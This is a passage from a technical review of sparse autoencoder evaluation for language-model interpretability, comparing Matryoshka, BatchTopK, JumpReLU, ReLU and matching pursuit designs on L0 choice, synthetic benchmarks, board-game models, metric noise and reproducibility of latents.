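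A smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2 started from the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8. The latents drifted away from the true features, so the mixing wasn't just a result of training getting stuck in a poor solution. A latent for one feature gained a positive component of another if the two often appeared together, and a negative component if they rarely did. In a language model, for example, a latent for French poetry could include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

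They also prove that, for a simplified SAE with too few active latents, any small step towards mixing lowers the error. The proof covers only positive mixing, because feature strengths are always positive, so the evidence for negative mixing comes from the experiments.

Mixing caused by a low L0 is closely related to hedging, but it comes from a shortage of active latents instead of total latents. In their earlier work on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that varying L0 between about 5 and 200 had only a minor effect on hedging compared with varying width. The two results may be compatible, because the hedging measure could miss mixing caused by a low L0. Hedging is measured by adding new latents and checking what the old ones lose, and adding latents doesn't let more of them fire on each token.

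Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the correct L0 for a real model by averaging the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder columns. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their columns overlap and the average rises. On the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Sparse probing performance with 16 latents, measured on a separate set of over 100 tasks, peaked close to the L0 below which the average rose sharply. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for this layer at around 200 to 250, and found that most public SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring them, have an L0 below 100.

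They acknowledge that the similarity curve can be almost flat over a wide range, so it is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. Absorption also makes decoder columns overlap and gets worse at low L0, so the curve can't show which problem caused the overlap. Both problems are reasons to avoid a very low L0.

Their estimate is well above the L0 of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend in SAEBench, partly because the tests differ. The SAEBench range also has to suit automated interpretability, which gets worse as L0 rises. And when a concept is spread across several latents, probing with 16 latents suffers less than SAEBench's main test, which uses only one.

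### What this means for comparisons at equal L0

If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, the sparsity-fidelity frontier is most misleading at low L0, where an SAE with the true features would reconstruct activations less accurately than one that mixes them. The designs in SAEBench differ most on loss recovered below an L0 of 100, which is less than half of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's L0 estimate for the same layer. Better reconstruction in that range could come from a better design or from more mixing, and the curve doesn't show which.

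A poorly chosen L0 may also harm some designs more than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing when L0 was high. They suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, BatchTopK's single threshold seemed too low for some latents and too high for others. Their JumpReLU SAEs used a newer Anthropic recipe in which the threshold also affects how the other weights train, so SAEBench's JumpReLU SAEs may not have the same advantage.

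Comparing different widths at the same L0 has a similar problem. A narrow SAE can represent fewer features, so its correct L0 is lower. In the 50-feature experiment, the correct L0 was 11 for a full-width SAE but 7.6 for one with 25 latents. An L0 of 80 may therefore be further below the correct value for a 65k SAE than for a 4k one, which could explain some of the decline with width. The results from Ghosh and colleagues give this explanation mixed support. Widening BatchTopK from 16k to 65k worsened the absorption score by 0.157 at an L0 of 80 but only 0.052 at 160, which fits the explanation. However, the same widening worsened the SCR score more at an L0 of 160 (by 0.126) than at 80 (by 0.093).

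Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka's lead fades at about the L0 they consider correct for flat SAEs, so the lead may partly come from tolerating low L0 values better. A fairer test would also compare each design at its own best L0. Among the 16k SAEs from Ghosh and colleagues, Matryoshka still beats ReLU on this comparison, with a best SCR of 0.459 against 0.283. BatchTopK and JumpReLU have results at only two L0 values, which are too few to identify the best.

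In the 50-feature experiment, starting with an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 still gave the correct features, but starting at 2 and raising it to 11 did not. When the correct L0 is unknown, it is safer to start training with a value that is too high than one that is too low.

### Choosing width and L0 for a task

These ranges are rough, since most of the evidence comes from one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

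| Task | Width | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace activations with little harm to the language model's predictions | as wide as possible | above 200 |
| Read and label individual latents | 16k or more | below 100 |
| Detect a concept with a small group of latents | no clear preference | about 200 |
| Remove a broad concept by ablating about 20 latents | 4k–16k if flat, 16k–65k if Matryoshka | 50–200 |
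| Change one attribute with a trained mask | 65k | above 400 |
| Monitor a general concept with few gaps | 4k–16k if flat, any tested width if Matryoshka | above 150 if flat, 40–200 if Matryoshka |
| Use one SAE for several of these tasks | 65k Matryoshka | 50–150 |

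## Comparisons where the true features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so SAEBench can check only a small part of each dictionary. Researchers test sparse autoencoders more directly on artificial activations built from known features, and on networks trained on board games, where a program can compute the state of the board.

### A synthetic model with 16,384 features

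Earlier synthetic tests were mostly small, like the 20-dimensional tree that Bussmann and colleagues used, and each paper built its own. *SynthSAEBench* provides a much larger one that anyone can reuse. It has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and generates each activation in four steps:

1. Draw the features that fire. The most common has a base rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, with weak random correlations between them.
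2. Apply the hierarchy. In total, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees with four levels, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together.
3. Give each firing feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add them up, and add a fixed offset.

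On average, 34 features fire at once. The cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, so repeated runs are practical.

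This test is easy in one respect, because every feature is a direction and every activation is a sum of directions, as SAEs assume. If a design fails here, the cause can't be that a language model stores its features in some other form.

### Scoring directions and firing

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the decoder columns align with the true feature directions. It pairs each column with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that maximize total absolute cosine similarity, and averages that similarity over the pairs. A perfect dictionary scores 1. At 0.78, a typical column is still quite far off, since its component perpendicular to the true direction is 80% as long as its component along it.

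F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. Each latent serves as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder column. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

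and the benchmark averages it over all latents.

### How five designs scored

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each. They didn't test TopK or Gated SAEs. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reached its target, which avoids the missed targets that complicate comparisons in SAEBench.

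| Design | Reconstruction | MCC and F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | poor | best |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK | intermediate | intermediate, nearly tied |
| ReLU | poor | poor |
| Matching pursuit | best | poor |

SAEBench shows the same pattern for Matryoshka, and its result is less likely to be noise because, for most SAEs, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the charts.

Even so, Matryoshka's F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. Each probe has the same form as a JumpReLU latent, since both compare a weighted sum of the activation with a threshold. An SAE with the right weights could therefore match the probes, so the shortfall comes from the weights that training finds.

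Later work on the same synthetic data supports this. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin ran Anthropic's Claude model as a largely unattended research agent. The resulting Matryoshka SAE raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Its training started with a higher L0 and gradually lowered it. The early latents learned only from the losses of their own prefix and the full dictionary, not from those of the prefixes in between. The encoder also gained a step that decodes a first estimate and uses the remaining error to refine it.

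An MCC of 0.84 may be close to the limit for this width. When Chanin gave a 4,096-latent decoder the true feature values, so it only had to learn the directions, MCC reached only about 0.87. The rest of the gap is probably due to feature hedging, because the dictionary is so narrow.

Chanin suspects that these improvements partly overfit this one synthetic model. The new encoder seemed to break on language models at the setting that worked best on the synthetic one.

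### Precision, recall and dead latents

No L0 gives a latent both high precision and high recall. For example, if a feature is present in 1,000 samples, its latent in a sparse SAE might fire 600 times, 580 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.97, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.73. In a denser SAE, the latent might fire 1,600 times, 960 of them correctly, which raises recall to 0.96 but lowers precision to 0.60, for an F1 of 0.74.

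Precision falls at a higher L0 because smaller pre-activations get through, so latents fire on interference as well as on weak features. Most designs did well at an L0 of about 25, below the true average of 34, as we would expect from SAEs that have latents for only some of the features.

MCC is less sensitive than F1 to a high L0, because a latent can keep pointing in the right direction while firing too often. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the same data to audit SAEBench's metrics. As L0 rose, MCC stayed high, while for most designs F1 reached a clear peak and then fell.

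The dead latents that weaken Matryoshka SAEs at the lowest L0 values still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive during training. One likely reason is that the early latents take most of the active slots, which leaves few for the rest when L0 is only 15. The usual auxiliary loss also gives dead latents in the early prefixes a poor training signal, because it trains them on the small error left by the whole dictionary instead of the much larger error left by their own prefix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

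### Matching pursuit and accidental overlap

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced matching pursuit SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The other designs compute every latent at once from the original activation. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time:

1. Find the decoder column that best matches the activation.
2. Activate its latent and subtract its contribution.
3. Repeat with whatever is left.

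Costa and colleagues tested SAEs on a tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs avoided this but gave siblings negative overlaps, the same flaw Nabeshima had seen. Only matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings.

On the larger synthetic model, however, matching pursuit also fits accidental overlap between features. Suppose a rare feature with strength 4 is present but has no latent. Once the SAE has accounted for everything else, this feature remains, with a squared error of 16. Matching pursuit then picks the closest column, which belongs to another feature. If their cosine similarity is 0.15, that latent fires at 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 and removes 0.6² = 0.36 from the error, so reconstruction improves slightly even though the latent's own feature is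 absent. At least 12,288 features have no latent of their own, so there is nearly always something left to fit this way. A JumpReLU latent would usually stay at zero for a pre-activation as low as 0.6.

To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap, which made reconstruction worse in every design except matching pursuit. Matching pursuit's reconstruction improved while its MCC and F1 fell.

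Results on a real language model closely match the synthetic ones. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compared matching pursuit with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 32k latents and L0 values of about 85 and 265. Matching pursuit reconstructed best but did worst on sparse probing and absorption, while Matryoshka reconstructed worst and had the least absorption. Matching pursuit was also far slower to train, because each of its many selection steps takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. Chanin describes the post as not rigorous, and it covers only a few SAEs.

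### When feature strengths vary widely

Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations between features, their firing rates or the depth of the trees. But when they made each feature's strength vary more between appearances, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 10, plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best MCC at the high end. MCC rose for every design as the variation increased.

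Greater variation produces some very strong activations, which make the true directions easier to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why ReLU SAEs benefit most. Shrinkage may do less damage to strong activations, since the L1 penalty reduces a value of 20 by the same amount as a value of 4. That could explain why ReLU SAEs catch up with designs that don't have shrinkage, but not why they beat them.

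F1 fell for every design, and the test itself seems to cause part of the drop. Feature strengths are drawn with an average of 4 to 5 and a standard deviation of 10, so about a third are negative, and the model sets these to zero. By the paper's definition, a feature still counts as firing on those samples, but it adds nothing to the activation, so no SAE could detect it.

The ReLU result is a reason for caution about the main ranking, since nobody knows how widely feature strengths vary in a language model.

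### Chess and Othello

Board games provide known features in a network that learned its own representation. In the 2024 paper that introduced p-annealing, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on language models that had been trained only on transcripts of chess or Othello games. Such a model has to track the board to predict legal moves, and a program can check whether, for example, there is a knight on f3.

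They used two scores. Coverage finds the single latent that best detects each property and averages the resulting F1 scores. Board reconstruction selects every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property, and predicts the property whenever any of them fires. Shi and colleagues give the best results for chess alongside two reference points:

| Source of the prediction | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
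|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SAEs on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The SAEs clearly find information that the model learned, but much less of it than supervised probes do, as in the synthetic test.

Absolute scores depend on which board properties are counted. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which has little information about the board, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares were included and 0.01 when they were not. For Othello, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) points out that leaving out blank squares removes a third of the properties from the numerator but not the denominator, so coverage can't exceed 0.667.

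Bussmann and colleagues ran both tests on the chess model with Matryoshka, ReLU, p-annealing, Gated and TopK SAEs. Matryoshka scored about as well as the others on both tests up to an L0 of about 150, and somewhat worse above that. They note that the model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is a large share of its capacity. They gave more weight to their results on Gemma 2 2B, which is closer to the models people want to interpret.

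The scores may also hide Matryoshka's main advantage. Suppose one latent detects a knight on f3 except in the opening, where a more specific latent fires instead. Both latents have high precision, so board reconstruction uses both and misses nothing. Coverage would be lower because of the gap, since it uses only one latent per property. But most of the board properties are specific facts about one square, and neither score tests for a general latent such as "my piece is on f3", the kind that nesting protects.

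### Does the tree favour Matryoshka?

SynthSAEBench has the opposite bias. Its most common features fill the trees from the top down, starting with 128 roots, then 512 children, then 2,048 grandchildren. The 4,096 most common features, roughly the ones an SAE of this width can learn, therefore all belong to trees. The 5,504 features outside the trees are the rarest and hardly affect the result.

The Matryoshka SAEs had prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three match the sizes of the top three levels. The match is unusually close, though not exact, because each prefix includes the previous ones. Parents are also at least as common as their children and slightly stronger on average, which avoids cases where a Matryoshka SAE learns a strong child before its weak parent.

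Matryoshka still led in a version with two children per feature and six levels below each root, so its success doesn't depend on the exact shape of the trees. But every reported variation still has trees.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three features and Matryoshka recovered one. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, and JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%. Matryoshka had no advantage here, but nesting can't be the main reason it failed, since BatchTopK doesn't use nesting and did almost as badly.

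Korznikov and colleagues then tested the same four designs on SynthSAEBench. Their score was the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any latent, averaged over features:

| Design | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

This puts Matryoshka last on the benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put it first. The two experiments also differ in setup. Either these SAEs had more than 4,096 latents or the average covers fewer than 16,384 features, because 4,096 latents could not average 0.825 over 16,384 nearly perpendicular directions. Korznikov and colleagues also reused the settings from their own synthetic test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for this data and gave Matryoshka its improved auxiliary loss. Training settings may therefore matter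 as much as the SAE design. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's lead as an artefact of simple synthetic data, because they found no similar advantage on Gemma 2 2B.

Building a hierarchy into SynthSAEBench is reasonable, since many concepts in language are hierarchical and SAEBench's first-letter test shows absorption in real models. But this means Matryoshka's lead on SynthSAEBench is evidence about hierarchical features. How far that lead carries over to a language model depends on how many of the model's features are hierarchical, which nobody has measured.

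## Whether the differences hold across repeated runs and other models

Most comparisons so far scored each SAE once, after a single training run, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's lead in such a comparison may come from its design, from chance in training or scoring, or from something particular to Gemma 2 2B.

### How large a gap has to be

Chanin's audit ran each test five times on the same SAE to measure random variation in the scores. A difference between two single scores is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 3.93 times the standard deviation of the repeated scores. The multiplier is large partly because both scores are noisy and partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

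This gives the thresholds already mentioned, 0.035 for one-latent probing and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents. For SCR and TPP with 20 latents, SAEBench's main setting, Chanin's standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.016 give thresholds of about 0.031 and 0.063. The table compares these thresholds with the gaps between the 65k SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B:

| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Matryoshka minus BatchTopK, L0 of 80 / 160 | JumpReLU minus BatchTopK, L0 near 80 / 160 |
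|---|---|---|---|
| One-latent probing | 0.035 | +0.051 / +0.032 | −0.013 / −0.012 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.031 | +0.172 / +0.150 | −0.006 / +0.029 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.063 | +0.072 / +0.091 | +0.003 / −0.007 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | +0.023 / +0.005 | −0.002 / +0.011 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | −0.011 / +0.025 | −0.018 / −0.037 |

Matryoshka and BatchTopK differ by more than the threshold in eight of the ten comparisons, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK do so in only three. The second result fits the earlier finding that the flat designs are hard to tell apart.

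These thresholds are too low for comparing designs, though, because they leave out variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer with three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.026 for one-latent probing, about three times what Chanin found by rescoring one SAE. For RAVEL it was 0.049, compared with 0.001 from rescoring. If those figures are right (three seeds is very few), two single runs would have to differ by about 0.07 on probing and 0.14 on RAVEL to be distinguishable from training variation, and no gap in the table is that large.

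A lead that recurs in several independent pairs is still some evidence of a real difference. Matryoshka beats BatchTopK on one-latent probing at both widths (16k and 65k) and both L0 values. On RAVEL, it wins both comparisons at 65k but loses both at 16k.

### Very different SAEs and very similar ones

Chanin also trained two new sets of SAEs, with 32,768 latents in each SAE, to test whether they ranked in the same order on different metrics. The first set had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with L0 values of 50 and 100, trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This suggests that the rankings broadly agree when SAEs are very different, but these four SAEs varied in both design and L0, so the result can't show which difference the agreement reflects.

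The second set consisted of four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many prefix sizes they drew at each training step, from one to four. In this set, the average correlation between metrics fell to 0.08. Even one-latent and ten-latent probing, two versions of the same test, ranked the variants in partly opposite orders.

Chanin trained each variant three times, which makes it possible to divide the variation in scores among the variant, the training seed and the point in training. The variants differed clearly on only seven of the 34 metrics. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of live latents. The other three are RAVEL and the newer 113-task probing test, run with one latent and with five. In SAEBench's original one-latent probing test, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

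On nine metrics, the best variant was different with each seed. By itself, this is weak evidence against consistent differences between the variants, because choosing the best variant at random would produce about 13 such metrics.

The result matters most for choosing the details of a design. Bussmann and colleagues chose fixed prefixes over random ones, and five prefixes over three or ten, partly because of small differences on concept tests. These differences may not hold after retraining. The evidence for reweighting the inner losses is stronger because Chanin and colleagues trained ten SAEs for each setting. Extra prefixes also seem to worsen reconstruction, since the variant with the fewest prefixes in Chanin's set had the lowest reconstruction error with every seed.

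### The case against SCR and TPP

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, partly because they are noisy. SCR tests whether ablation can remove an unwanted signal such as gender, and TPP tests whether ablation can damage one class's probe without damaging the others.

SCR and TPP can both fall as an SAE trains, so a researcher who relied on them could stop training early. With 50 or more ablated latents, TPP fell during training in all four SAEs of the first set. SCR fell in all four with 500 ablated latents, and in both BatchTopK SAEs with only 10, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

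The other evidence comes from SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with known features. Chanin built versions of SCR and TPP for it and scored 35 trained SAEs alongside a perfect one, whose latents are the 4,096 most common true features with exactly the right values. With 10 latents ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. TPP scores with 10 latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true features. For SCR scores, that correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents ablated but −0.64 with 500.

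SCR probably fails because it ablates a fixed number of latents. In a perfect SAE, one or two latents carry the unwanted feature. The test zeroes ten, and the other eight or nine ablations can only remove information that the classifier should keep. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents avoids this damage. The penalty for keeping concepts separate therefore grows with the number of latents ablated.

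The argument from falling scores is less convincing at small settings, where the decline in SCR may be real. The argument assumes that training makes an SAE better at everything, but training can worsen absorption, which should lower SCR. In the 65k SAEs from Ghosh and colleagues with an L0 of 80, more training data worsened both absorption and SCR for BatchTopK and improved both for Matryoshka. Chanin's own results are similar. With 10 or 20 latents, SCR fell in the BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly in the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50.

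That defence doesn't explain the perfect SAE's poor rank, or why SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often features fired or how much their strengths varied. Each of those variations had only five trained SAEs, though. SCR with 20 or fewer latents seems to contain some information about quality, but not enough to settle a ranking, and TPP looks worse.

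### Which of Matryoshka's wins remain

Of the five wins that Karvonen and colleagues reported for Matryoshka SAEs, two rest on these metrics:

| Reported win | Reliability of the metric | Evidence for the lead on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | poor | large, and far above scoring noise |
| TPP | very poor | slightly above scoring noise |
| RAVEL | repeatable when rescored | small at 65k, reversed at 16k |
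| Sparse probing | moderate | consistent over BatchTopK, but ReLU does as well |
| Absorption | not audited | very large at low L0 and 65k |

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka's "5 of 8" wins become three of six, and two of those three are weak. On RAVEL, the 65k JumpReLU SAE from Ghosh and colleagues beats the Matryoshka SAE at the higher L0, 0.630 to 0.624. On sparse probing, their 16k ReLU SAE with an L0 of 84 ties the best Matryoshka SAE at 0.806.

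Matryoshka's lead on absorption is the difference that holds up, although nobody has published a noise estimate for it. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on different amounts of data give a rough estimate. As the data increased, their BatchTopK SAE with a width of 16k and an L0 of 80 had absorption scores of 0.947, 0.928, 0.950 and 0.907, so differences of 0.02 to 0.04 may not mean much. Matryoshka leads by 0.230 at a width of 65k and an L0 of 80, but by only 0.003 at a width of 16k and an L0 of 160.

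### Pythia-160M

Karvonen and colleagues also trained every design on Pythia-160M, and there Matryoshka's lead on SCR is absent. Ghosh and colleagues trained four of the designs on a different layer of the same model and found no lead either. These are their SAEs with the lower L0 setting, or the strongest penalty for ReLU, after 500 million tokens:

| Design | Width | L0 reached | Absorption score | SCR | TPP | One-latent probing |
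|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16k | 163 | 0.560 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.727 |
| JumpReLU | 16k | 138 | 0.889 | 0.204 | 0.199 | 0.711 |
| BatchTopK | 16k | 125 | 0.875 | −0.184 | 0.202 | 0.695 |
| Matryoshka | 16k | 118 | 0.942 | −0.187 | 0.232 | 0.702 |
| ReLU | 65k | 408 | 0.288 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.731 |
| JumpReLU | 65k | 322 | 0.737 | 0.162 | 0.191 | 0.700 |
| BatchTopK | 65k | 268 | 0.782 | −0.061 | 0.224 | 0.684 |
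| Matryoshka | 65k | 279 | 0.950 | −0.154 | 0.228 | 0.706 |

One possible explanation is that such a small language model has few general concepts for nesting to protect. The absorption scores are evidence against this. Matryoshka leads BatchTopK by 0.067 at 16k and 0.168 at 65k, so the nested loss still reduces absorption.

The SCR test seems unreliable on this model, where several scores are negative. The 16k BatchTopK SAE scored 0.189 after 5 million training tokens, 0.027 after 50 million and −0.184 after 500 million, although its absorption score hardly changed. Because SCR scores vary this much with the amount of training data, they are weak evidence about the SAE's design.

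Another problem is that the 65k JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs missed their target L0 of 80 and reached 268 or more, above the range where Matryoshka does best on Gemma 2 2B. The Pythia-160M results therefore support Matryoshka's advantage on absorption, are unclear on SCR, and show no advantage on one-latent probing, where ReLU scores highest at both widths.

### How much a random dictionary can score

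A small lead is easier to judge beside the score of an SAE that could not learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK SAEs in the normal way, and then again with one part restricted:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder columns stay at their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, each column can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
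- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and decoder learn.

These are the BatchTopK results on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Each restricted version has the initialization that the paper uses for its main results:

| Version | Explained variance | One-latent probing | Five-latent probing | RAVEL |
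|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match trained ones, so good scores don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

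No single restricted version matches the trained SAEs on every metric. Saying that the restricted versions "match" them is too strong, because it relies on choosing the best version separately for each metric. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

The soft-frozen version is also much less random than it sounds. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Without training, the best of 73,728 random columns would have a similarity of about 0.09 to a given direction. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn an approximate version of a feature, which may be enough for RAVEL.

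The frozen decoder does well partly because sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents fire, not on the decoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder columns of a trained SAE. The SAE's scores on both tests stayed the same to within noise, while RAVEL dropped from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR to about zero.

Despite these objections, the restricted SAEs help judge the size of gaps between designs. On one-latent probing, learning the decoder directions instead of leaving them random raises the score by 0.029, while Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK at 65k is 0.051 or 0.032. It seems unlikely that nesting improves a dictionary more than learning it does, so a gap of this size is weak evidence of how good the directions are. On RAVEL, holding the decoder near its random start raised the score by 0.008, which is more than Matryoshka's lead of 0.005 at an L0 of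 160.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure absorption, SCR or TPP, and they tested Matryoshka only on artificial data, so their result doesn't affect the strongest evidence for nesting. They recommend training restricted versions of every new design. Doing this for a Matryoshka SAE would show whether low absorption requires a learned dictionary.

### Whether SAEs that score alike learn the same latents

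Two SAEs can have nearly the same scores but different dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens. They compared the SAEs trained on fewer tokens with the 500-million-token SAE of the same kind.

They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent has a counterpart if both pairings choose the same partner for it. It counts as shared only if, in addition, both cosine similarities are above 0.7. On Gemma 2 2B:

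| Design | Training tokens | Latents with a counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The scores leveled off as the number of tokens increased. For the 16k BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80, loss recovered was 0.979 with 5 million tokens, 0.985 with 50 million and 0.987 with 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues report the same pattern on the other two language models.

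A latent's counterpart in another run can be a poor match. In one pair with low similarity, the latent in the smaller run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its counterpart responded to LaTeX code and mathematical formatting. In a pair with high similarity, both latents responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

The percentages may even be too high. In two of the three published example pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights would probably share fewer latents. Paulo and Belrose had earlier compared runs that differed only in their seed and found that about 30% of latents recurred on Llama-3-8B.

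Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, an SAE trained on a random subsample learns the same latents as one trained on all the data. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that the loss has only one best dictionary. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for a real language model.

The higher figures for ReLU matter most for choosing a design, but they need confirmation from a second source. The paper's main examples pair a 65k ReLU SAE with a 16k BatchTopK SAE, so these two rows may differ in width as well as design.

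### Massive activations and repeated runs

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (November 2026) trained five SAE designs on eight language models, with three to five seeds each. The SAEs were fairly narrow, with four latents for each number in the activation vector, and the target L0 was about 64. They counted a latent as shared if another run had a decoder column whose cosine similarity to the latent's own was at least 0.7.

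They looked at the whole dictionary and at the 50 most important latents, meaning those whose ablation most increases next-token loss:

| Design | Gemma 2 2B, all / top 50 | Pythia-160M, all / top 50 | GPT-2, all / top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 58.0% / 80.5% | 49.0% / 9.0% | 46.6% / 5.5% |
| BatchTopK | 60.3% / 72.5% | 44.5% / 9.5% | 42.6% / 17.5% |
| JumpReLU | 61.2% / 76.0% | 44.7% / 14.5% | 42.8% / 11.5% |
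| Gated | 57.2% / 79.0% | 46.4% / 87.0% | 41.1% / 11.0% |
| ReLU | 71.3% / 97.0% | 78.1% / 96.5% | 78.0% / 100.0% |

ReLU SAEs have the worst reconstruction of the five but are the most reproducible on all three models. On Pythia-160M and GPT-2, the most important latents in TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are the least likely to recur.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values on a few tokens, often the first one in a text. These values can be so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations. The share is 78% in Gemma 2 2B, 93% in Pythia-160M and 97% in GPT-2.

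An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many ways. Suppose the direction has strength 10 on some token. One latent that points exactly along it can fire at 10, or two latents tilted 60 degrees to either side of it can each fire at 10. Each tilted latent contributes 5 along the direction, and their sideways components cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, and if *k* is 64 the second latent doesn't increase the loss, so training a TopK SAE doesn't favor either one. Different seeds lead to different sets of tilted latents. Ablating a tilted latent breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which makes that latent look important.

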